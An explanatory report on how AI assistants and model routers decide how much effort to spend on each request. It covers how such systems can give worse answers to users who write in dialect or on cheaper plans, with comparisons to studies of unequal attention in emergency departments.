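# Unequal answer quality when AI assistants match effort to judged importance

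## What does it mean to match effort to importance?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude put more work into some answers than others. Some requests go to a large, slow, expensive model and others to a small, quick one, and a single model may reason at length before it replies or reply straight away. More and more, software makes that choice for each message, based on what the message looks like. This is mostly sensible, since a request for a rhyme needs less work than a tax question. But if the software tends to underrate the importance of requests from people who write in a certain way, or who seem to belong to a certain group, those people get worse answers and have no easy way of finding out.

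A tenant who comes home to an eviction notice might type, "My landlord has put a notice on my door saying that I must leave within fourteen days. I am two months behind on my rent. What should I do?" Or the tenant might give the same facts by typing, "landlord put paper on door say i out in 14 day. 2 month behind rent. what i do".

Suppose the assistant handles the first message carefully. It asks which city the tenant lives in, looks up the rules there, works out how much time is actually left, and finds an office that gives free legal help. It answers the second message with a few friendly lines about talking to the landlord and perhaps seeing a lawyer. Nothing in those lines is false, but they are much less useful to a tenant with fourteen days, who has no other answer to compare them with.

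That pair is invented, and a system might instead treat the halting message as a sign of distress and put more effort into it. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) report a real pair in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. They asked Rufus, Amazon's chatbot, shopping questions in several dialects of English. When asked "is this jacket machine washable?" on a jacket's product page, Rufus answered correctly from the fabric and care details. When asked "this here jacket machine washable?", a dialect-conversion tool's version of the question in African American English, Rufus replied with links to other jackets. The exchange doesn't reveal whether Rufus put less effort into the second question or put in as much effort and misunderstood it. These are different faults, and distinguishing them requires some terms.

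Register is the variety or style of language in which someone writes a request, such as a dialect or second-language English. A persona cue is anything in the context that suggests who the user is, such as a name, a biography or the register itself.

### Effort, and why anyone rations it

Effort is what a system puts into one answer: the strength of the model, the length of its reasoning, its use of tools such as web search, and its checking. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's programming tool, explains that the effort level affects more than thinking time. It also governs how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a long task before checking in with the user. At low effort, Claude is more inclined to ask the user for context than to work something out for itself. A tenant who has the paperwork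 to hand and can describe it will find such a question easy to answer, but a tenant who doesn't or can't may abandon the conversation.

Several parts of a system can set effort. A router is software that assigns each request to a tier, which is one of a ranked set of models or effort levels. Sending a request to a stronger tier is called escalation. A reasoning budget limits how much step-by-step working a model may do before it answers. Sometimes the model itself sets the effort. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes Claude as evaluating each request and deciding whether to think and how much.

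Money is the first reason not to put full effort into every answer. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of routing methods, explains that a provider with only one model must either waste a powerful model on simple questions or use a small one that can't handle some hard questions. The waste adds up, since a billion people a week use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Users also have reasons not to want full effort every time, because higher reasoning settings take longer and use up a subscriber's allowance faster (Axios, *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model*, 2026).

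And many users just want a quick reply. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI lowered two thinking-time settings in January because it had observed that users prefer faster responses, and it lowered one of them again in February. The January change also lowered the Extended setting by accident. OpenAI restored it on 4 February, so for more than three weeks people who chose Extended got less thinking than it used to provide. The mistake wasn't aimed at any group, but it shows how easily the effort behind a setting can change while its name stays the same.

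### Difficulty, stakes and need

An importance estimate is a system's assessment of how much effort a request deserves, based on the request and its context. It can be an explicit number, such as a router's score, or it can be implicit in a model's trained tendency to put more effort into some requests than others.

In practice, builders mostly try to estimate difficulty, meaning how likely a weaker or quicker attempt is to get the answer wrong. Moslem and Kelleher list clues that include text length, rare words, idioms and sentence complexity. The tenant's second message is short and its grammar is bare, so it looks easy by some of those clues, though an odd spelling might count as a rare word and make it look harder. None of these clues reflects the risk of losing a home.

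The stakes of a question are how much the person loses if the answer is wrong, such as their home. Stakes often don't match difficulty. A hard logic puzzle in the weekend paper has no stakes, while a wrong answer to an easy question like "What number do I call for an ambulance in France?" could kill someone.

What ought to govern effort, one would think, is need: the benefit the person would in fact get from more effort, whatever the system estimates. Need depends on difficulty and stakes together, and also on whether the extra work does any good. A rough formula helps. Let *q* be the chance that a quick attempt goes wrong, *r* the chance that a careful attempt goes wrong, and *L* the loss to the person if the answer is wrong. Then

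need ≈ (*q* − *r*) × *L*

Here *q* is the difficulty and *L* is the stakes. With some made-up numbers, and loss on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Request | *q* | *r* | *L* | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend logic puzzle | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ambulance number | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 0 |
| What to do about an eviction notice | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100 | 20 |
| "Will the judge take my side?" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 | 0 |

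The ambulance question has enormous stakes but needs no extra effort, because the quick answer is already as good as the slow one. The question about the judge is both hard and serious, but extra effort doesn't help if no amount of work can predict the ruling. More work does improve the answer to the eviction question.

The formula is crude because it treats an answer as either right or wrong, when the tenant's poor answer mostly lacked detail, and because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of effort that help in different ways. Moslem and Kelleher report that long step-by-step reasoning mainly improves answers on complex mathematics and logic, with limited gains elsewhere. So the tenant may need someone to look up the local rules much more than they need longer reasoning.

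Still, it shows what a system misses by estimating difficulty alone. RouteLMT, a translation router in the same survey, estimates how much the large model would improve on the small one, which is close to (*q* − *r*) and a better target than difficulty. But it still leaves out *L*, and a system that leaves out *L* will put more effort into the logic puzzle than into the eviction notice.

### What the user is worth to the company

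A company may also set effort by the user's commercial value, which isn't in the message. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the thinking levels by plan. Plus subscribers can choose Medium or High, while Extra High and Pro require a Pro, Business or Enterprise plan. People on the free plan, or on Go (which Axios priced at $8), get none of these levels. They have a "Think" button for harder questions, which runs on Luna, a smaller model than the Sol model that users on the higher plans get. They also bring in some money through advertisements, which OpenAI began testing on those two plans in the United States in February 2026.

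Commercial value is not necessarily connected to difficulty, stakes or need. Identically worded eviction questions can get different amounts of effort on free and Pro accounts without any judgement of the message. A tenant two months behind on rent may also be unable to afford a Pro account.

How much a free user loses by this is less obvious than the price list suggests. In August 2026 OpenAI tested its models on financial, medical and legal prompts that called for factual detail. Answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common from Luna than from the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common from Sol. Luna's error rate was therefore nearly a fifth higher than Sol's (38% of the old model's rate, compared with 32%), but this gap was much smaller than either model's improvement over the old one. The comparison doesn't show how much the higher thinking levels add.

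Unlike importance estimates, plans are also public. Free users know that a better tier exists and that it costs money, but a user whose message looked unimportant doesn't know that a better answer was available or why they didn't get it.

### From unequal answers to a gap

A quality-of-service gap is a difference in the quality of the answers that groups with equal need receive. The term comes from research on algorithmic harms, the ways software can hurt people. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of that research, credits "quality-of-service harms" to Sarah Bird and colleagues. Bird co-wrote *Fairlearn* (2020), a Microsoft white paper about a toolkit for testing the fairness of AI systems. Its example of such a harm is a face recognition system that doesn't consistently recognise people with particular skin tones.

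The white paper distinguishes this from another harm, in which a system unfairly allocates opportunities, resources or information. Its example is résumé-screening software that withholds jobs from women because it learned from a workforce with few women. The idea of this second harm is somewhat older. The 2022 review traces it to Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. The Fairlearn toolkit's online guide, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, refers readers to a keynote on types of harm that Crawford gave in 2017 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

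Microsoft's paper defines unfairness by its effects on people, not by its causes, because causes overlap and are hard to tell apart. Under this definition, nobody has to show that a designer or the training data was prejudiced before calling the tenant's worse answer a harm.

In older systems, allocation harms and quality-of-service harms were fairly easy to tell apart. As Fairlearn defines it, a quality-of-service harm can occur "even if no opportunities, resources, or information are extended or withheld". The distinction is less clear when an assistant sets its own effort, because effort is a resource and an answer is information. It helps to have a separate term for unequal effort, so this report uses "allocation gap" to mean a difference between groups in the effort they receive for equal need.

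Either gap can exist without the other. If one group's questions about ambulance numbers go to a weaker model but the answers are equally good, there's only an allocation gap. If two groups get the same model and the same reasoning budget, but the model misunderstands one group's dialect, there's only a quality-of-service gap. Equal effort can even cause a quality-of-service gap, because a message that is hard to parse may take more work to answer equally well. A system that puts the same effort into both of the tenant's messages might therefore answer the harder one worse.

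Both definitions include the words "for equal need" because some requests need more effort than others. Suppose one group uses an assistant mainly for programming and another mainly for recipes. The first group will get more effort on average, but that isn't evidence that the assistant neglects the second. Averages over all traffic can't separate this kind of difference from a gap. A paired audit tries to do so by sending the same request in two versions that differ only in a cue about the user, as with the jacket, and comparing the results.

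Even then, people can disagree about what counts as "equal need". Someone who writes a short message may want a short answer, while a tenant who struggles with formal English may have fewer other sources of help and so need *more* from the assistant. The definitions also don't settle when less effort amounts to unfair treatment.

### Where a gap can enter

The choice of effort can make answer quality unequal, as when a router, or the model itself, rates the tenant's second message as minor and puts little effort into it. Wording can affect that choice. Anthropic tells users that adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message encourages Claude to think on that turn. The opposite instruction doesn't reliably reduce thinking on two recent models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. These are explicit requests, and researchers have to measure whether dialect or grammar has a similar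 effect.

Answer quality can also differ between groups when the model puts the same effort into every request. Speech recognition showed a similar gap before the current assistants existed. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* cites research that found word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The software was worse at recognising some voices than others, which can explain the gap without any difference in effort. A fairer router would not have helped the people it misheard. The same could happen with text if a model was trained on too little text in a dialect to interpret it well, or if it makes wrong assumptions about the writer.

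Users also respond differently to a poor answer. Some rephrase the question, press the Think button, or try another assistant, while others accept what they got. The 2022 review counts the extra work of getting a system to perform as a harm in its own right, which it calls "increased labor", and quotes a user of voice recognition: "I modify the way I talk to get a clear and concise response." *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) applies the same category to generative AI.

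Retrying can create a gap in answer quality between two groups whose first answers were equally good. Suppose each group gets a poor first answer 20 times in 100. If one group spots and repairs half of those, it ends with 10 poor answers, while a group that repairs only a tenth ends with 18. Repair depends on recognizing that something is wrong, and the tenant asked about the notice because they didn't know what a good answer would contain.

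## How do AI systems set effort for each request?

The assistant receives both of the tenant's messages as text, and the system has to decide from that text how much effort to give each one. The simplest systems count words. Others use a trained classifier, ask a language model to judge, try a small model first, or let the model that answers decide. All of these methods approximate the same rule, and looking at that rule first makes it easier to see what they miss.

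### The ideal rule

Extra effort is worth buying when the person's need is greater than *c*, the extra cost of a careful attempt. With the earlier formula for need (error chances *q* for a quick attempt and *r* for a careful one, and a loss of *L*), the rule is to escalate when

(*q* − *r*) × *L* > *c*

with *L* and *c* in the same units, such as dollars.

The computing part of *c* is often tiny. LiteLLM makes a gateway, which is software that a company puts between its application and the AI models it rents. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* compares ways of choosing among three of Google's Gemini models. Answering all 300 test prompts cost $9.32 with the strongest model and $0.25 with the cheapest, a difference of about three cents per prompt. If careful work lowers the tenant's chance of a bad answer by 20 percentage points, as in the made-up numbers earlier, the strongest model is worth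 the extra three cents when a bad answer would cost the tenant more than 15 cents.

Extra effort also takes up the user's time, which *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) values at the mean US hourly wage of $33.54, or about 56 cents a minute. If the stronger model took a minute longer, a bad answer would have to cost the tenant about $3 for the extra effort to be worthwhile. An eviction costs far more than that, so a system with even a rough estimate of the stakes would almost never answer this question with low effort. But the provider pays for the computing while the tenant bears the loss, and a provider that counted only its own money would use a much smaller value for *L*.

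Real systems estimate some of these terms and ignore others:

| Method | What it reads | What it estimates | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and length rules | Words in the message | A stand-in for *q* | *r* and *L* |
| Trained classifier | The message, in light of past ones | *q*, or roughly *q* − *r* | *L* |
| Language model as judge | The message and a description of the tiers | Whatever the description asks for, usually *q* | *r* and *L* |
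| Cascade | The small model's answer | Whether that answer is wrong | *r* and *L* |
| Model sets its own reasoning length | The request and the working so far | Whether more thinking will help | *L* |

Cost mostly enters as a cut-off that somebody sets in advance.

### Scoring words and length

Bifrost's *Complexity Router*, the documentation for another gateway, sets out a keyword rule in detail. The software gives each request a score between 0 and 1, based mainly on the user's latest message:

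| Signal | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 30% | "function", "api", "debug" |
| Reasoning phrases | 25% | "step by step", "explain why" |
| Technical terms | 25% | "architecture", "kubernetes", "latency" |
| Length | 10% | Longer messages score higher |
| Simple phrases | −5% | "hello", "thanks", "what is" |

A request that scores below 0.15 goes in the Simple tier. The Medium tier starts at 0.15, Complex at 0.35 and Reasoning at 0.60. The company that runs the gateway assigns a model to each tier. In Bifrost's example, Simple requests go to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and Reasoning requests go to Claude Opus 4.5.

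Take the tenant's casual message: "landlord put paper on door say i out in 14 day. 2 month behind rent. what i do". If none of its words is on the keyword lists, only length can add to the score, and length can add at most 0.10. The message is Simple. (The application's own instructions can add a little to a score, and so can requests for exhaustive answers, but this message asks for nothing of the kind.)

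Bifrost's documentation includes the technical message "step by step, explain why the authentication flow fails". It contains two reasoning phrases, and any two of those force a request into the Reasoning tier, whatever its score. Bifrost therefore sends this message about a software fault to the strongest model, while the eviction notice goes to the weakest.

Like the casual message, the tenant's carefully written one has no keywords and scores at most 0.10, so the rule handles both badly. But a tenant who wrote "Explain why my landlord can do this, step by step" would get the strongest model. People pick up that phrasing from using AI a lot or reading advice about prompts, and it has nothing to do with how much they stand to lose.

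TrueFoundry's *Complexity-based Routing* describes a similar rule with three tiers. The signals that push a request most strongly toward a higher tier are also code, requests for reasoning and technical vocabulary, in that order. Long prompts, numbered steps and more than three question marks push it up too. Very short prompts and phrases such as "what is" and "how many" push it down. Customers can't change the keyword lists.

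The two products also handle conversations differently. Bifrost blends the latest message with up to ten earlier ones, so a reply like "go ahead" can get the same score as the hard question before it. TrueFoundry's rule ignores earlier messages, but customers can turn on a "sticky" setting that keeps a session on the tier of its first message until the session has been inactive for a set period, which the customer chooses from between five minutes and an hour. TrueFoundry's examples class "Hi, thanks!" as Simple, so with this setting on, a tenant who said hello before describing the notice could be kept on the small model for the rest of the conversation.

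A company can add the user's commercial value to such a rule in one line. One of Bifrost's sample conditions matches a request only if it scores as Reasoning and comes from a customer marked "premium".

### How well a keyword score works

LiteLLM tested its own keyword score, which also emphasises code and reasoning phrases. It gave 100 prompts to the cheapest and the strongest Gemini model, noted where the cheapest model's answer was worse, and checked whether the score had predicted this. It measured this with AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random prompt where the cheapest model did worse has a higher score than a random prompt where it did fine, counting ties as half. A score that predicts perfectly has an AUC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5.

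The complexity score got 0.524. On chat prompts alone it got 0.420, meaning that prompts where the cheap model fell short tended to get slightly lower complexity scores than the others. With so few prompts, the 0.420 may be due to chance. Neither result gives any sign that the score helped.

LiteLLM then ran its routers on a separate set of 300 prompts. The scoring rule sent 97% of chat prompts to the cheapest tier, although the cheap model was good enough for only half of them. On the maths and exam questions, which look much harder, the cheap model was good enough 90% of the time. Grading may explain part of this gap, since a judge can prefer one chat answer to another over small differences, while two correct maths answers are equally correct. Still, a stronger model made the most difference on the everyday messages that the rule classed as easy.

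The overall results were worse for the keyword router than its near-random AUC would suggest:

| Strategy | Cost | Win rate against the strongest model | Correct out of 90 checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the strongest model | $9.32 | 50.0% | 82 |
| Router that matches meaning | $3.89 | 46.8% | 82 |
| Always the cheapest model | $0.25 | 43.7% | 81 |
| Keyword router, tuned | $3.89 | 41.5% | 71 |
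| Same mix of tiers, assigned at random | $3.78 | 39.2% | 68 |

A win rate of 50% means that the answers were as good as the strongest model's. The tuned keyword router cost almost 16 times as much as the cheapest model and got ten fewer answers right, mainly because it sent most prompts to the middle-tier model. That model cost 14 times as much as the cheapest one but gave worse answers, so putting more effort into some requests made their answers worse.

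This is one test with one family of models, and the AI judge that compared the answers gave conflicting verdicts on 32% of pairs when their order was reversed. LiteLLM also has a newer keyword rule, so the benchmark may not describe what its customers get today. According to LiteLLM's *Auto Router*, the new version solved 27% more tasks than the old one, but the test set had only 21 tasks, so the difference is a handful of tasks at most.

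### Learning from past answers

The router that did better in LiteLLM's test compares the meaning of a new request with examples labelled by whether the cheap model was good enough. Other routers use a trained classifier to make a similar prediction. Moslem and Kelleher describe RouteLLM, which was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and on comparisons made by a language model. RouteLLM estimates the chance that a strong model's answer to a new request would beat a weak model's, and sends the request to the strong model if that chance is above a threshold.

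Like the translation router RouteLMT, RouteLLM takes into account what the strong model would add. But it uses the same threshold for every request, which amounts to the strange assumption that every wrong answer costs the same. The ideal rule is equivalent to escalating when *q* − *r* > *c*/*L*. A router that escalates whenever the gain is above some fixed *t* therefore follows the ideal rule with *L* set to *c*/*t* for everybody. If *c* is three cents and *t* is 0.2, the router in effect assumes that every wrong answer costs 15 cents, which may be about right for the weekend logic puzzle.

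Training data is also hard to get. To learn when a strong model helps, a router needs data on how both the strong model and the small one did on the same request, but a company's records normally hold only the answer it sent. Moslem and Kelleher describe a statistical method that corrects for this. The method has little data to use, however, if nearly all messages of some kind went to the small model. A company that had always sent messages in halting English to its cheapest model would have no record of how much a stronger model could have helped those users.

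Cloudflare's router is the only one described here that scores stakes directly. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026), published on 30 September, describes a classifier that runs on Cloudflare's own network and weighs the expected quality of an answer against its cost. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026) reports that the classifier scores complexity, ambiguity, stakes and context dependence. The casual tenant could benefit from the ambiguity score if missing words make a message look ambiguous and ambiguous messages get a better model.

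In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. That's a good trade when a mistake costs a few cents but would be a terrible one for an eviction, so a lot depends on how well the stakes score separates the two. InfoQ also reports that practitioners have asked how the stakes are carried through a long session. A tenant's first message might mention losing a home, but the tenth might be "ok and where do i send it", which doesn't show the stakes on its own.

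### Asking a language model

TrueFoundry's customers can replace the keyword rule with a language model. The gateway sends the user's message and a description of the three tiers to a small, fast model, which picks one. If the model hasn't replied within two seconds (by default), the gateway uses the keyword rule. TrueFoundry recommends using the model for specialised subjects where vocabulary is a poor guide to difficulty, which seems to cover most legal and medical questions from people who don't know the jargon.

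A language model could also assess the stakes of a request if instructed to. TrueFoundry describes its tiers by the kind of work involved, from quick answers and lookups to deep reasoning and long context. Following those descriptions does not require a model to assess consequences, such as whether someone might lose a home.

LiteLLM tested two such judges on 80 invented requests. Claude Haiku, a small general-purpose model, matched the tier chosen by the test's writers 73.75% of the time, and Jev, a specialised model, matched it 95% of the time. Those tiers were the writers' opinions about what each request deserved, so if they had underrated some kind of request, a judge with a perfect score would have underrated it too.

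Sun and colleagues ran a tougher test, because they knew how each task had turned out at each effort level. Models read a task description and chose an effort level before starting. Their choices were not consistently better than assigning effort at random. The tasks came from mathematics, science and programming, so the result may not apply to a tenant's question, but it suggests that a description often doesn't show how much work a task will take.

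### Trying the small model first

A cascade avoids some of this guesswork. The small model answers first, and the system checks its answer. If the answer looks good enough, the user gets it. Otherwise, the request goes to a larger model. According to Moslem and Kelleher, the check may use the probabilities the small model gave to its own words, another confidence score, or a separate verifier.

Sun and colleagues tested a version of this, which they call "naïve laddering". The model starts each task at its lowest effort level and moves to its highest only if the first attempt fails an outside check. Across eight models and four benchmarks, this did at least as well as always using the highest effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an AI agent performs through a command line, laddering raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%.

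Some of that gain presumably comes from having two tries. It also helps that top effort doesn't always beat low effort. When Sol went from high to extra-high effort on the same benchmark, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved at high effort. Much of this could be luck, since each task ran only once per level, but it means we can't assume *r* is lower than *q* just because the careful attempt takes more effort.

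Laddering works because programming tasks come with tests that show whether a solution is right, but there is no such test for advice about an eviction notice. The tenant's bad answer is fluent and contains nothing false, so the small model might give it a high confidence score, and a cascade would then not escalate. When the small model's confidence is low, a simple cascade escalates even if the larger model can't help, as with the question about which side the judge will take.

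(TrueFoundry's documentation uses "escalation" for something else. If a call to one model fails, because of a server error for example, the gateway tries another. A poor answer doesn't trigger this.)

### Leaving it to the model

Many models now set their own reasoning length. Moslem and Kelleher describe some methods in which the model chooses at the start whether to reason at all. Others have it answer first and then decide whether to continue. Still others monitor the reasoning and stop it early.

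The training behind this varies, and companies disclose only some of it. Sun and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with a charge for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word, and that the Kimi K3 model lost reward in training for exceeding a token budget on a problem. In simplified form, the reward for an answer under a per-token charge is

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if not) − *λ* × tokens used

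where *λ* is the charge. A model trained this way learns to keep thinking as long as more thinking raises its chance of being right by more than the charge. But every correct answer earns the same reward, so this is the fixed threshold again. Unless something else in training teaches the model that some mistakes are worse than others, the stakes don't enter.

A model might still respond to stakes when they are stated explicitly. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (August 2026), Fan, Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving seven reasoning models sets of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a single token budget for each set. The models could see how many points each question was worth and had instructions to maximise their total score. They could skip questions or take them in any order.

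The models mostly worked from top to bottom. The correlation between a question's position and the effort it received was −0.34 on average (where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that effort always falls with position), and it strengthened to −0.48 in the 20-question exams. The correlation between points and effort was 0.00 with 5 questions, 0.04 with 10 and 0.11 with 20. Harder questions did get more effort, but this effect shrank from 0.33 to 0.11 as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues think the models kept going once they had started a hard question, rather than planning to put more effort into it.

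This lowered all seven models' scores on the 20-question exams, by an average of 5 points compared with getting each question separately with an equal share of the budget. Asking the models to plan helped the five smaller ones reach more questions, from 40% to 54% of them, but didn't make them favour the more valuable questions.

Those five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were versions of DeepSeek-V4, so the strongest commercial models might do better. An assistant also doesn't normally answer its users' questions as one long exam. But these models hardly used the point values, which are about as explicit as stakes ever get for a model, and more explicit than anything in the tenant's message.

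### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI has tried several of these arrangements on a very large number of people. When it introduced automatic switching in ChatGPT with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it also retired several older models from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) found that losing GPT-4o was the biggest complaint among users on Reddit.

Paying users could still select the slower GPT-5 Thinking manually, up to a limit. Shortly after launch, BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reported that the limit was 3,000 messages a week for Plus subscribers and that automatic switches to Thinking didn't count towards it. Users who reached the limit could therefore still get Thinking, but only for messages that the router classified as hard enough.

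OpenAI reportedly removed automatic switching for Free and Go users in December 2025. For users on the other plans, it moved the feature into a settings menu on 17 March 2026 as "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to a copy of its announcement in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). It's less clear whether free users had automatic switching after that, because OpenAI's mid-2026 help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* calls GPT-5.5 Instant both the default for all logged-in users and "a single auto-switching system".

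According to the help page, ChatGPT also didn't always show that reasoning had taken place when Instant passed a request to Thinking and the reasoning was brief, so users could find it hard to know whether the model had reasoned. ChatGPT switched Plus and Go users to a "mini" version of the model after they sent 160 messages within three hours, until the limit reset. A person who had to keep rephrasing a question would therefore lose access to the better model sooner. Free users had lower limits, which could vary by market and system conditions.

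*OpenAI Introduces Enhanced Model Picker for ChatGPT* (Miller, 2026) reported that paying users got a new menu on 10 June 2026 with six settings, from Instant to Pro Extended. Automatic switching reportedly ended for Plus and Pro subscribers in September. This is consistent with OpenAI's release notes for 9 September, in which the company tells voice chat users to choose a model and a reasoning effort with the same controls as in text chat.

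The level of effort in ChatGPT now seems to depend mainly on the user's plan and what the user selects. OpenAI still influences how much thinking each level involves. According to its *Model release notes*, OpenAI tunes each model separately, and thinking times aren't directly comparable between models.

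## Who gets less attention from clinicians?

Emergency doctors were rationing effort long before AI assistants were. A doctor with eight patients has to decide, often minutes after meeting someone, how long to stay, which tests to order and whom to see next. Hospitals record these choices for billing and legal reasons, and they also record which patients came back sicker or died. Researchers can use these records to measure who gets less attention and, sometimes, how that affects their health. This is much harder to do for an AI assistant, because chat logs seldom include what happened to the user afterwards, such as whether a tenant kept their flat.

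As with AI, the main difficulty in comparing groups is that their needs may differ. A group that gets less time may be healthier, and adjusting for age and diagnosis never fully rules this out. Random assignment of patients to doctors helps a great deal.

### Patients who outrank their doctor

US military emergency departments come close to this. *How Power Shapes Behavior* (Schwab and Singh, 2023) analysed 1.5 million visits to them by active-duty patients from 2008 to 2017. Staff sort arriving patients by urgency and send each one to the next open bed, and patients can't ask for a particular doctor. The patients all have the same insurance and pay nothing. The doctors earn a fixed salary, so they don't earn more by ordering extra scans. The patients and most of the doctors have a military rank, which gives a rough measure of who has power over whom.

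Suppose two Army majors see doctors for the same complaint. One happens to see a captain, who is junior to a major, and the other sees a lieutenant colonel, who is senior. Schwab and Singh call the major who outranks the doctor a "high-power" patient and the other major a "low-power" patient. They compare majors with other majors, not with privates, because majors and privates differ in age and much else.

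That leaves a problem on the doctors' side. Captains tend to be less experienced, and they may order more tests for everybody. The comparison therefore subtracts what doctors of each rank do on average. In simplified form,

effect of outranking = (*E*₁ − captains' average) − (*E*₂ − lieutenant colonels' average)

where *E*₁ is the effort that the captain puts into the first major and *E*₂ is the effort that the lieutenant colonel puts into the second. The full calculation also adjusts for the diagnosis, the hospital, the date, and the age, sex and race of both people.

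The study measures effort in relative value units, which American insurers use to price doctors' services. The units are meant to reflect the time, skill, mental effort and stress that a service involves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *What military doctors can teach us about power in the United States*, the final version, published in *Science* in 2024, found that doctors put 3.6% more effort into high-power patients than into low-power ones (the 2023 draft had 2.5%). High-power patients were also 15% less likely to need a hospital bed within 30 days.

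The 15% is a relative figure. In the draft it came to about three fewer admissions per thousand patients, which sounds small, but the extra care was also very cheap. Schwab and Singh priced it at $2.35 per patient and a hospital stay at $11,700. Those numbers fit the rule for when extra effort is worth buying:

(*q* − *r*) × *L* = 0.003 × $11,700 ≈ $35, compared with *c* = $2.35

So the extra effort was worth about 15 times its cost, even if we count only the hospital bill as a loss. The near-random assignment gives some reason to think low-power patients would have benefited as much. If so, they should have received the extra effort too.

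The size of the effect warrants caution. Patients outranked their doctor in only 1.4% of visits, or about 21,000, because doctors are always officers and 91% of the patients were enlisted. When Schwab and Singh looked only at the 110,525 visits by officers, the results were similar but less precise. But they also ran the effort calculation with 3,072 combinations of adjustments, and high-power patients received more effort in every one.

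A 15% fall in admissions also seems large for a 3.6% increase in effort. Relative value units may miss some of what the doctors did, such as listening for longer or checking a detail twice. But some of what the draft counts as extra resources isn't obviously good for patients. High-power patients got more opioid prescriptions, which Schwab and Singh treat as a sign that the doctor believed the patient's account of the pain.

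A second test compared patients who came in the year after a promotion with patients who came in the year before a promotion to the same rank. The same doctors put 1% more effort into the recently promoted patients. Doctors can see a patient's rank but don't know when it last changed or is about to change. This test is weaker than the main one because patients usually know that a promotion is coming and may time their visits around it. The recently promoted patients were also about a year older and had slightly more long-term illness.

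### The other patients that day

On days when doctors saw at least one high-power patient, such as a colonel, they gave their low-power patients 1.9% less effort. Those low-power patients also had a 3.4% higher risk of returning to the emergency department or being admitted within 30 days.

The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence about effort. When the draft analysed returns and admissions separately, neither rise was statistically significant at the 5% level. Schwab and Singh also measured overlap by the day, so some patients counted as overlapping with the colonel may have gone home before he arrived. The true effect on patients in neighbouring beds would then be larger than the measured average.

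Doctors may give higher-ranking patients extra effort because they fear the trouble a senior officer could make for them, or just because they respect the rank. Retirement helps to tell these explanations apart, because retired colonels can no longer give orders but people still call them "Colonel". The Los Angeles Times reports that patients continued to get the extra effort for up to five years after they retired, which points to respect for the rank. Schwab told Federal News Network that he regards this as "suggestive evidence", and that caution seems right, because a retired colonel may still have friends in command.

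Some of the effect could also come from the patients, since colonels are used to speaking up. But both patients in each comparison have the same rank and are presumably about equally assertive, so this would matter only if patients pushed harder when they noticed that the doctor was junior. A military doctor whom Schwab and Singh interviewed pointed out that patients often can't tell who is junior, since doctors may be in scrubs. The chief of one emergency department said that doctors are supposed to ignore rank but admitted that "human nature takes over".

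White doctors put less effort into Black patients than into white patients, whether or not the patient outranked them. They raised their effort for patients who outranked them by about the same amount for both races. A Black patient who outranked a white doctor got about as much effort as a white patient who didn't. Among Black doctors, the increase was more than 17 times as large for Black patients as for white patients, but only 3% of the doctors were Black, so that number is weak evidence.

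### Who waits

Civilian patients have no military rank, so studies of civilian hospitals mostly have to rely on statistical adjustment. In *Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care*, Sangal, Su and colleagues (2023) looked at nearly 315,000 visits to two American emergency departments between July 2017 and February 2020. Staff scored each patient's urgency from 1 (such as a cardiac arrest) to 5 (such as a medication refill). Patients were supposed to go in order of urgency, and those with the same score in order of arrival.

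Only 53% of visits followed that order exactly. In 28.8% of visits, someone with a less urgent score, or with the same score but a later arrival, went ahead of the patient at least once.

Patients on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, were passed over 11% more often than patients with private insurance, after adjusting for urgency, crowding, staffing and time of arrival. The rate was 6% higher for Spanish speakers than for English speakers, and 5% higher for Black and Hispanic patients than for white patients. Most of these groups were also less likely to go ahead of somebody else. Medicaid patients' odds of doing so were 19% lower than those of privately insured patients.

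Many of these decisions may have been sensible. Two-thirds of the patients who went ahead of someone more urgent had a score of 4, and staff may have been able to treat a minor problem quickly without using a bed that a sicker patient needed. The harm that Sangal and colleagues could measure was also small. Patients overtaken by someone less urgent had 3% higher odds of leaving before their care was complete, but there was no clear link with coming back within 72 hours.

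Among the 10,634 most urgent visits, which included strokes, gunshot wounds and cardiac arrests, the study found no significant social differences in who was passed over. Staff may have less room for bias when the need is obvious. But these were only 3.4% of all visits, so the study could easily have missed a gap of 5% or 10%.

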